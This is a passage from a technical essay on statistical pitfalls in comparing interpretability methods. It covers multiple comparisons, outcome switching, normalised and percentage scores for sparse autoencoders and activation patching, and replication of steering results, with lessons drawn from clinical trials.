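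A claim that A wins on every metric needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because requiring every test to succeed doesn't raise the chance of a false positive. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. All four p-values in the Holm example are below 0.05, so they would support the claim that A wins on every metric, provided the researcher had committed to claiming nothing if any of the four tests had failed.

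This commitment reduces power. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. With eight metrics, the chance of detecting all the effects falls to 17%, and restoring it to 80% would take about 30 seeds per method instead of 16. The loss is smaller when the metrics are positively correlated. The FDA rejects compensating for the loss with a looser significance threshold, such as 6% or 7%, because each effect is supposed to be essential.

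SAE architectures often trade one metric against another, so there may be no architecture that wins on every metric. A more realistic claim is that A is better on one metric and not worse by more than a stated margin on the others. Medical researchers call the second part non-inferiority. If the claim requires both parts to hold, it also needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

Heart trials often combine heart attack, stroke and death into a **composite outcome**, which counts whichever happens first. A composite needs only one test, but it can hide which component produced the result. In one kidney trial that the FDA describes, 52% of first events were a doubling of a blood marker, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A drug could improve such a composite mainly through its least important component, so the FDA wants the components reported as well.

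Karvonen and colleagues argue that SAEBench's metrics can't be meaningfully combined, because users have different priorities and the metrics differ in scale and noise. The re-scoring experiments support the point about noise, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for sae-probes at k = 5 and 0.022 for SCR top-500. SCR would therefore contribute about 99% of the scoring variance in a plain average of the two. RAVEL's disentanglement score is itself a composite, which is why an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5.

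### Outcome switching

These rules all assume that the researcher chose the claim before seeing the results. The best evidence on how often people keep to such a choice comes from medicine. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing the outcomes in each paper with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began.

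Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, and two of the five journals rejected every letter. Some editors defended outcome switching. One journal suggested that it was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected. Readers can't check whether it did without seeing the original outcomes.

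A discrepancy doesn't prove bias, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't measure whether the changes made treatments look better. They cite an earlier review that found some evidence of this. In the eight studies that examined the question, switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

Switching is easier in interpretability because the metrics have many settings. SAEBench calculates SCR and TPP after removing 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 latents. Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. An author could justify either choice after seeing the results, and without a dated plan nobody could tell when the choice was made.

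### Matryoshka SAEs and SAEBench's own comparison

The choice of metric matters most when metrics disagree about large differences. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE architectures by training more than 200 SAEs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Besides the scores already described, they used three others:

- **Loss recovered** measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.
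- **Absorption** measures how often a general latent fails because a more specific one has taken over. A latent for words beginning with S might be silent on a few such words that have latents of their own.
- **Unlearning** measures whether suppressing some latents removes the model's knowledge of biology without harming its other knowledge.

On the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at L0 values from 40 to 200. However, they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Judging architectures by reconstruction, as most earlier papers did, would have meant rejecting Matryoshka SAEs even though they led on most of the other metrics.

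Other comparisons showed the same reversal. Gated SAEs beat p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but did worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, but the widest ones were best at sparse probing with k = 1 when L0 exceeded 200.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on proxy metrics don't reliably lead to better practical performance. Their results clearly show that reconstruction doesn't predict the other scores, but they are weaker evidence about practical performance because those scores are mostly proxies too. They describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic rather than practical, and SCR and TPP did badly in Chanin's later audit. RAVEL is the only one of Matryoshka's five wins to which neither objection applies.

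The result also depends on the base model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, so they based their main comparison on Gemma. That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't rule out that Matryoshka SAEs help less in small models.

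### Testing the metrics on known features

Researchers can use synthetic data to find out which score to believe when scores disagree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations for *SynthSAEBench* from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when a general one is. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, using five seeds for each architecture and sparsity level.

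They scored each SAE by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and its F1 score. To compute MCC, they paired latents with features one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, then averaged the similarity over the pairs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

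Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction, the same pattern as in SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the feature directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, while their MCC and F1 scores fell. The SAEs seem to have used the accidental overlaps between features to reduce reconstruction error.

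This makes Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench more credible as a sign of better latents. But the synthetic features are linear directions by design, and nobody knows how closely they resemble a real model's features. The ranking of the other architectures can also change. Ordinary ReLU SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied a lot. The comparison also omitted plain TopK SAEs, which did best when Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark.

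Chanin used this synthetic model to audit the metrics themselves, rebuilding sparse probing, TPP and SCR as tasks about known features and applying them to 35 SAEs (five architectures at seven sparsity levels). A valid metric should rank these SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC does. As a control, Chanin repeated two of the tests on rare features that the SAEs were presumably too narrow to have learned, where scores should not correlate with MCC. Chanin used k = 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing and removed 10, 100 and 500 latents for TPP and SCR.

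| Score | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, rare features | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing works as intended, but at k = 16 nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, which leaves little room to separate good SAEs from better ones. TPP scores track the features an SAE hasn't learned more closely than the ones it has learned. SCR looks valid when the evaluator removes 10 latents, but at 500 it tends to rank better SAEs lower. Even at 10, an artificial SAE whose latents exactly matched the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

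The exact correlations should be read with some caution. The SAEs differ in sparsity as well as architecture, and MCC tends to rise or level off as L0 grows, so any score that rises with L0 would also correlate with MCC. The results also depend on the choice of MCC as the standard: sparse probing's correlation with F1 at k = 16 is −0.22. Chanin accepts a metric that tracks either standard, which gives each metric two chances to pass. SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, and correlations from five points vary widely by chance.

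### Training, agreement and a shuffled decoder

A metric should also improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. The decline already noted at 500 removed latents also occurred at 50 and 100, for both TPP and SCR in all four SAEs. At 10, the standard setting, SCR still fell in both BatchTopK SAEs. In one of them it dropped by 0.065 per billion tokens, which is large compared with its scores of 0.174 and 0.287 on the two Gemma Scope SAEs. TPP rose in all four SAEs at 10, although the audit's introduction describes it as getting worse with training in general. The case against TPP at that setting rests on its near-zero correlation with MCC.

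Chanin then asked whether different metrics rank the same SAEs in the same order. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for these four very different SAEs, but 0.08, close to no agreement, for four similar Matryoshka variants. Which variant appears best could therefore depend on the choice of metric.

The 0.44 average probably overstates the agreement between distinct metrics, because it includes several versions of the same score. The audit also highlights a correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10, but with only four SAEs, a correlation at least that negative arises by chance 38% of the time. The low average for similar SAEs is more informative, but it doesn't show that the metrics measure unrelated properties. Most of the metrics couldn't distinguish differences between these variants from noise across training seeds and snapshots, and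 noisy rankings disagree even when the metrics measure the same thing.

Metrics can also agree because they fail to detect the same flaw. Chanin took a trained Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent kept its pattern of activity but got another latent's decoder direction. The shuffled SAE is useless for reconstructing or editing activations. A second control had random weights and the same L0 as the original.

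| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

(These runs used a reduced version of the benchmark, so the scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.)

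Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerpretability use only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder can't affect them. A paper can therefore report that a new method wins on all three without giving any evidence about its latents' directions. Shuffling the decoder sharply lowered the RAVEL and SCR scores. The TPP score also fell. Chanin considers that drop well outside the noise, but the original SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

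### Dropping weak metrics or reporting them all

Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, RAVEL disentanglement and autointerpretability, and avoiding SCR, TPP and RAVEL's separate cause and isolation scores. Dropping a bad metric removes a chance for a false win and makes any correction for multiple comparisons less severe. It also stops readers from giving weight to a score that may rank better methods lower, as SCR top-500 might do with SAEs.

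Authors also have good reasons to keep reporting such metrics. An author who drops SCR after losing on it has switched outcomes, even if SCR is flawed, and readers can't tell whether the loss or the audit prompted the decision. The evidence against SCR and TPP comes from one language model and one family of synthetic data. Without them, RAVEL would be the only metric left in the shuffling experiment that tests the decoder, although a reconstruction score would also detect a shuffled decoder.

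The recommended metrics haven't all passed the same tests. RAVEL and autointerpretability need real text or a real language model, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features. They are recommended because their scores are repeatable and rise during training, but a metric's scores could do both without measuring quality. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that variants of autointerpretability give different estimates of how far one architecture leads another.

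Dividing outcomes into primary, secondary and exploratory, as the FDA does, can provide most of both benefits. Authors can choose one or a few primary metrics in advance, using evidence from SAEs other than the ones they are comparing, and apply the correction that their claim requires. The same correction plan should cover any secondary metrics that will support further claims. Authors can report the remaining metrics in an appendix as exploratory results, without correction, and base no claims on them. For an SAE, a sensible primary pair would be sae-probes, which tests the encoder, and RAVEL disentanglement, which also depends on the decoder. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores should appear beside the disentanglement score so that readers can see whether the edits changed anything.

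## Percentage improvements and normalised scores

Papers often report the difference between two methods' scores as a percentage, or rescale the scores so that one reference point is 0 and another is 1. Both involve dividing by another number. If that number is small or noisy, it can affect the result more than the difference between the methods does.

### Expressing one difference

Suppose method B classifies 80% of texts correctly and method A 84%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

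| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | A − B | 0.04 |
| Relative change | (A − B) / B | 5% |
| Log ratio | ln(A / B) | 0.049 |
| Rescaled score | (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor) | 0.60 for B, 0.68 for A |
| Relative change in errors | (0.16 − 0.20) / 0.20 | −20% |

The rescaled score uses guessing as the floor and perfect accuracy as the ceiling. An author could accurately describe this result as a 5% gain in accuracy, a 13% gain in the rescaled score or a 20% cut in errors.

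Counting errors instead of successes can also change which of two improvements looks larger. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 10% to the successes and removes 10% of the errors. Going from 0.90 to 0.94 adds 4% to the successes but removes 40% of the errors.

The log ratio has the advantage of being symmetrical. If A scores 50% more than B, then B scores 33% less than A, but the log ratios are 0.41 and −0.41. For small differences, the log ratio is almost equal to the relative change.

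### Averaging percentages

When a paper compares methods in several configurations, it can average the scores and then take a percentage, or take a percentage in each configuration and average those. The two can differ widely. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, compares two ways of choosing which SAE latents to use for steering. The existing method uses an "output score", and the new one uses a measure called Δ Token Confidence. These are the average steering scores for Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model:

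| SAE architecture | Output score | Token Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.369 | 0.353 | −4% |
| Gated | 0.389 | 0.143 | −63% |
| JumpReLU | 0.157 | 0.258 | +64% |
| ReLU | 0.177 | 0.393 | +122% |
| TopK | 0.187 | 0.300 | +60% |

(Another chart in the paper gives 0.424 instead of 0.353, but only 0.353 agrees with the paper's overall average.)

Token Confidence averages 0.289 and the output score averages 0.256, so Token Confidence is 13% better by the ratio of means. But the average of its percentage improvements in the five rows is 36%. If we instead average the output score's percentage improvements over Token Confidence, the output score is 9% better. When we average percentages here, the choice of denominator determines which method comes out ahead.

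This happens because a score can't fall by more than 100% but can rise by any amount, so rows with small denominators dominate the average. The ratio of means doesn't have this problem. Neither does the average log ratio, which gives a lead of about 16% for Token Confidence here and the equivalent deficit for the output score.

### Percentages of scores near zero

When an interpretability metric's typical scores are close to zero, even a very large percentage improvement can be noise. When Chanin re-scored a Gemma Scope SAE five times, TPP top-10 had a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010. The minimum reliable difference between two single scores is therefore 3.93 × 0.010 = 0.039, or 157% of the mean. A paper could report that its SAE scored 0.060 on TPP, a 140% improvement over a baseline of 0.025, when the two SAEs were equally good.

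For sae-probes at k = 5, the mean was 0.800 and the minimum reliable difference was 0.008, or 1% of the mean. A 2% gain on sae-probes is therefore much stronger evidence of a difference than a 100% gain on TPP top-10, although most readers would assume the opposite.

Noise in the denominator also biases the percentage upwards. Suppose two equally good SAEs score 0.015 and 0.035 on TPP by chance. The reported change is a gain of 133% if the new SAE has the higher score and a loss of 57% if it has the lower one. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected result is a gain of 38%.

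### Choosing a floor

Percentages can also understate a difference, if a weak baseline already achieves much of the score. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, a trained SAE scored 0.72 on sparse probing at k = 1 and a partly random one scored 0.69. A gain of 0.01 would be only 1.4% of the trained SAE's score, but a third of its lead over the partly random one.

The size of that fraction depends on the floor. Using the unrounded score of 0.721, a gain of 0.01 amounts to:

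| Floor | Floor's score | Gain as a share of the distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.4% |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 4.5% |
| SAE with a random encoder | 0.638 | 12% |
| SAE with a random decoder | 0.692 | 34% |

The SAE with a random encoder is the better floor of the two partly random SAEs because sparse probing doesn't use the decoder, so 12% is the fairer figure. Chanin warns that someone who doesn't know how high a random SAE scores could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

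Rescaling makes a difference easier to interpret but adds no evidence that it is real. Dividing by a fixed number changes the difference and its standard error by the same factor. A gain of 0.01 in sparse probing at k = 1 is well below the minimum reliable difference of 0.035, so it could be noise whether it is reported as 1.4% or 34%.

### Patching recovery and circuit faithfulness

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", but overwrites some activations with the saved ones. If this makes the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris", those activations carried the relevant information. The usual measure is

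recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Recovery in activation patching is a rescaled score, with the corrupted run set to 0% and the clean run to 100%. If the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 after patching, recovery is 6/8, or 75%. Circuit faithfulness has the same form, with the full model's preference set to 100%.

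The score can go above 1, however, because the clean run or the full model isn't a true maximum. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that some attention heads consistently reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose helpful heads add 6 to this preference and harmful ones subtract 2, so the full model's preference is 4. A circuit with only the helpful heads has a faithfulness of 150%. A circuit that misses all of the harmful heads and a third of the helpful contribution scores 100%, even though it is incomplete.

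Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output has moved from the original. It penalises changes in either direction, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

Recovery becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar results, because its denominator is the difference between them. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, ran into this problem when they patched models that judge whether two texts have the same author. Some of these models give similar scores to all pairs of texts. With a clean score of 0.82 and a corrupted score of 0.80, a patched score of 0.85 would be a recovery of 250%.

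For their main results, Kulumba and colleagues therefore used rank recovery, the share of cases in which the patched model still ranks the right author's text above the other. It always lies between 0 and 1, and no single case can dominate it, but it ignores any change too small to alter a ranking. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such measures can make an important component look irrelevant, or make whichever component pushes the model over the threshold look solely responsible. They consider these measures better suited to confirming a circuit than to searching for one.

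Another response is to clip recoveries, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This removes the extreme values but introduces a bias. If a patch has no real effect and noise gives recoveries of −0.5 and 0.5 equally often, the true average is 0, but the clipped average is 0.25.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used clipped recovery to study why a model changes its answer when told that a professor favours a wrong one. It patched activations from a run without this hint into a run with it, and compared questions where the hint changed the answer with control questions where it did not. In several tests, recovery was lower for the changed answers than for the controls.

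That could mean the patches missed the mechanism, but the denominators could also explain it. Suppose the hint lowers the preference for the right answer by 4 on one question and by 0.5 on a control. A patch that restores 0.5 on both recovers 12.5% of the drop on the first and 100% on the control. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the denominators varied and sometimes changed sign, and that clipping created ceiling effects. They conclude that the lower recovery isn't direct evidence of a weaker mechanism.

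*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) leaves values above 100% unclipped and reports them as overshoot, which lets readers see when it happens.

Papers also differ in how they average faithfulness over prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages the numerator and the denominator over all prompts before dividing, while *The Validation Gap* (2025) divides for each prompt and then averages. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the circuit's is 3 and 0.3, and the floor is 0. The ratio of the means is 3.3/4.1, or 80%, while the mean of the ratios is (75% + 300%)/2, or 188%. Faithfulness scores from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the papers used the same formula.

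*The Validation Gap* adds connections to a circuit until its average faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. With either formula, an average of 100% can come from some prompts at 50% and others at 150%, so the spread across prompts matters too.

Many papers turn faithfulness into a yes-or-no decision, and the result can depend on the cut-off. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. On the Mary-and-John task, the ordinary model needed fewer connections to reach 70% faithfulness, and the two tied at 80% to 85%. To reach 95%, the ordinary model needed 16,000 connections and the resistant one 2,000. The paper discounts the comparison below 85% because neither circuit reproduces the behaviour well enough there. The result still changes from a tie at 85% to an eightfold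 difference at 95%, so plotting faithfulness against circuit size is more informative than using a single cut-off.

The floor also matters for circuits. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that faithfulness can change substantially with the ablation method, so it tests its own sets of attention heads under several interventions.

### Loss recovered

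Loss recovered is the most common normalised score for SAEs. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the language model predicts text better. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the loss with the original activations, H* the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ the loss with the activations set to zero. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%.

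The difficulty is that setting activations to zero does far more damage than almost any attempt at reconstruction. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 13.0 with zeros and 6.0 when the average activation replaces every activation. Two SAEs then compare as follows:

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with reconstruction | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Loss recovered, zeros as floor | 98% | 97% |
| Loss recovered, average as floor | 93% | 90% |
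| Loss added by the SAE | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With zeros as the floor, both SAEs look nearly perfect and almost identical, yet B adds 50% more loss than A. If both SAEs are scored with the same floor, the choice of floor can't change which ranks higher, but it does change the size of the gap. Scores from papers that use different floors aren't comparable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns against comparing scores based on zeros with scores based on averages. Reporting the added loss itself avoids the need to choose a floor.

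*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) makes the same criticism and proposes instead estimating the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. The paper's SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual formula, but the resulting loss was that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

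The compute-based figure shows that a loss of 1.8% can be more serious than it looks. But calculating it requires knowing how the model's loss falls as training compute grows, and few people outside the company that trained the model know this. Later papers continued to use the older score. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), for example, uses zeros as the floor.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

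Wang and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper shows how percentages can affect a study's main claims. They asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. Each SAE in their balanced grid of 90 had about 16,000 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens.

An SAE's interpretability score was the average autointerpretability score of 100 randomly chosen latents. Its steering score came from steering the model with each of those latents on ten instructions, half used to choose the steering strength and half to measure the result. As in AxBench, a language model gave each output three ratings, here from 0 to 2. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

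The pooled rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation was weaker, at 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.36). The correlation ranged from 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs to −0.22 for those with an L0 of about 520, so some of the pooled correlation may come from sparsity.

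SAEs with higher loss recovered tended to be less interpretable (τ = −0.43) and worse for steering (τ = −0.24). This is further evidence that a high reconstruction score doesn't mean better latents, although sparsity may partly explain these correlations.

**Choosing latents.** Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. Δ Token Confidence amplifies one latent and measures how much the model's confidence in its most likely next word changes. For each SAE, they tried several subsets of the latents with the most extreme changes and kept the subset that steered best. These are the average steering scores:

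| Base model | No selection | Output score | Token Confidence | Gain over no selection | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 0.195 | 147% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.228 | 133% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 0.147 | 104% |

The smallest model had the largest percentage gain, and the paper suggests that relative gains shrink as models grow. But the middle-sized Qwen model had the largest absolute gain, and its percentage is lower only because it started from a higher score. Three models are also too few to show a trend with size. The percentages make it easy to miss that the best average score, 0.399, is only about a fifth of the maximum of 2.

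In the paper's table, the new method, Token Confidence, beats the output score by 41% for Gemma 2 2B, 37% for Qwen and 13% for Gemma 2 9B, or about 30% overall. The abstract gives the improvement as 52.52%. That figure appears to come from subtracting one percentage gain from another. The paper gives gains over no selection of 146.28%, 132.89% and 103.73% for Token Confidence, and 74.87%, 70.43% and 80.03% for the output score. The average difference is 52.52, but this is in percentage points of the score without selection, not a percentage of the output score's result.

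The paper also states that Token Confidence did better than the output score with every architecture on all three models, but its chart shows the output score ahead in 3 of 15 cases.

The paper reports only one SAE for each combination of model, architecture and sparsity, with no repeated training seeds. This seriously weakens its claim that BatchTopK gave the most stable gains, because each architecture's average on one base model covers six SAEs that differ in sparsity, with no estimate of how much results vary between seeds. It matters less for comparing the two selection methods, because both can be applied to the same SAE. Across the 90 SAEs, Token Confidence beat the output score by 0.079 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.026 to 0.131.

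That interval doesn't account for the search over subsets. The paper describes no equivalent search for the output score, which used subsets of the same size, so some of the lead may come from unequal tuning.

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22). Wang and colleagues conclude that the link vanishes among the best steering latents and can even become negative. But the interval allows a weak positive link, and the only significant subgroup correlation is positive, at 0.47 for TopK SAEs. Scores based on a few selected latents are also noisier, which would weaken any correlation. Steering with only the most interpretable 10% of latents changed the average score by −35%, +10% and −19% on the three models, which more directly supports the paper's general point that interpretability is a poor guide to which latents steer well.

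### Advice from clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same choice when they measure something like pain before and after treatment. Vickers (2001) simulated trials in *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome in a controlled trial is statistically inefficient* and compared four ways to analyse them: the final score, the change in score, the percentage change, and analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which estimates the treatment's effect after adjusting for each patient's starting score. ANCOVA had the most statistical power and percentage change had the least. Percentage change was very sensitive to how much the starting scores varied, and Vickers argued that it would also tend to produce skewed data and wouldn't correct for differences between the groups' starting scores.

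Vickers advised against using percentage change in the statistical analysis. Researchers who want to report a percentage can analyse the scores themselves, then divide the estimated effect by the average starting score.

The same procedure works for comparing interpretability methods, with the older method's score in place of the starting score. In Wang and colleagues' study, the absolute lead over the output score was 0.079 and the output score averaged 0.260, so the relative lead was 30%, with an interval of about 10% to 50%. The published 52.52% is above that interval. The interval treats the 0.260 average as exact, so a fuller analysis would resample the SAEs and recalculate the ratio of means each time.

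CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke might reduce it from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and it prevents a hundred times as many strokes in the first case. Readers of a paper on SAEs likewise need both scores to know whether a 50% improvement means a change from 0.02 to 0.03 or from 0.40 to 0.60.

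### When a ratio is the better scale

Ratios are better for quantities that have a true zero, have no upper limit and tend to change by multiplication, such as training time, memory and circuit size. Reducing a circuit from 16,000 connections to 2,000 is a similar achievement to reducing one from 800 to 100, though the absolute differences are 14,000 and 700. The log ratio is the same for both, so it can be averaged over tasks without the largest circuit dominating the average.

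Ratios also help when activations differ in scale between models. If one model's activations are ten times larger than another's, the squared reconstruction error of an equally good SAE is a hundred times larger. Dividing one method's error by the other's on the same model removes this difference.

Other scores are already logarithmic, and for those an absolute difference is the natural choice. Adding 0.1 to the cross-entropy loss lowers the typical probability the model gives the correct next word by about 10%, whatever the original loss was. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference in patching experiments for a similar reason. Logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next word, and a component typically adds a fixed amount to them. Adding 2 to one logit can raise that word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

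Even where a ratio suits the quantity, its denominator has to be many standard errors above zero. A single TPP top-10 score of 0.025 is only 2.5 standard deviations above zero, too close for a useful percentage. Averaging 16 scorings would put it ten standard errors above zero, which is far enough, although the concerns about whether TPP measures quality would remain.

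## Published comparisons that did and did not replicate

A comparison with a fair baseline, enough seeds and a sensible metric can still depend on a choice its authors never varied. Other researchers usually discover this when they try to repeat the work. Researchers have published several attempts to replicate interpretability comparisons, and few clearly succeeded or failed.

### Ways of repeating a comparison

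| What the second team does | What a failure suggests | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code on the same data | An error or an undeclared choice | Whether the result holds with another seed |
| Repeats the study with new seeds, prompts or data | Luck in the first result | Whether it holds for other models or measures |
| Tests the claim in a new setting, such as another base model | A claim narrower than it sounded | Whether it holds in settings nobody has tried |

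A reversal is different from a failed replication. Suppose method A loses to method B, and a second team then improves A until it wins. Both results can be correct, because the second team tested a different method. The same applies when someone strengthens a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with ordinary probes, and the advantage of SAE probes shrank. To show that the first result was wrong, someone has to repeat the comparison with the original methods.

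A result that loses statistical significance when the study is repeated hasn't necessarily failed to replicate. Suppose the first study finds a lead of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.005, which gives p = 0.046, and a repeat of the same size finds a lead of 0.003, with p = 0.55. The estimates differ by 0.007, which is about one standard error of the difference (√(0.005² + 0.005²) = 0.007), so the gap is about as large as chance typically produces. Even if the true lead were 0.010, a repeat of this size would be significant only about half the time.

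### Steering with SAEs in AxBench

The best-documented dispute concerns steering. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. The descriptions were mostly written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. To steer with an SAE, they added the latent's decoder direction to the activations. They trained the supervised methods on up to 144 example texts per concept.

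GPT-4o mini rated each output from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. Half of the ten instructions for each concept were used to choose among 14 steering strengths. The table gives the scores for the larger model and two later results from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). ReFT-r1, a method from the AxBench paper, learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering.

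| Method | Scored by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no selection of latents | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, selected latents | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

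In AxBench, prompting and difference-in-means were the simple baselines that outperformed SAEs. Steering with a linear probe's direction did worse, scoring 0.098 compared with 0.165 for SAEs, averaged over both models. The paper's title, which says that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, is therefore true of only some of those baselines.

The steering scores have no confidence intervals, and the main experiments were not repeated with different seeds. This hardly matters for prompting, because its lead is so large. It is less clear that difference-in-means beats SAEs. On the larger model, it did so on 64.3% of concepts at layer 20 but only 52.2% at layer 31. With 500 independent concepts, the standard error of a win rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, so the result at layer 31 could be due to chance.

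Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels were part of the problem, but better labels might not be enough, because a latent that recognises a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. In one of their experiments, they used the training texts to pick the latent that best detected each concept. The average detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

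### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues use this distinction to select latents. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens it should promote. Then they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure how much the probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens rises. That rise, adjusted slightly for the token's rank, is the latent's output score.

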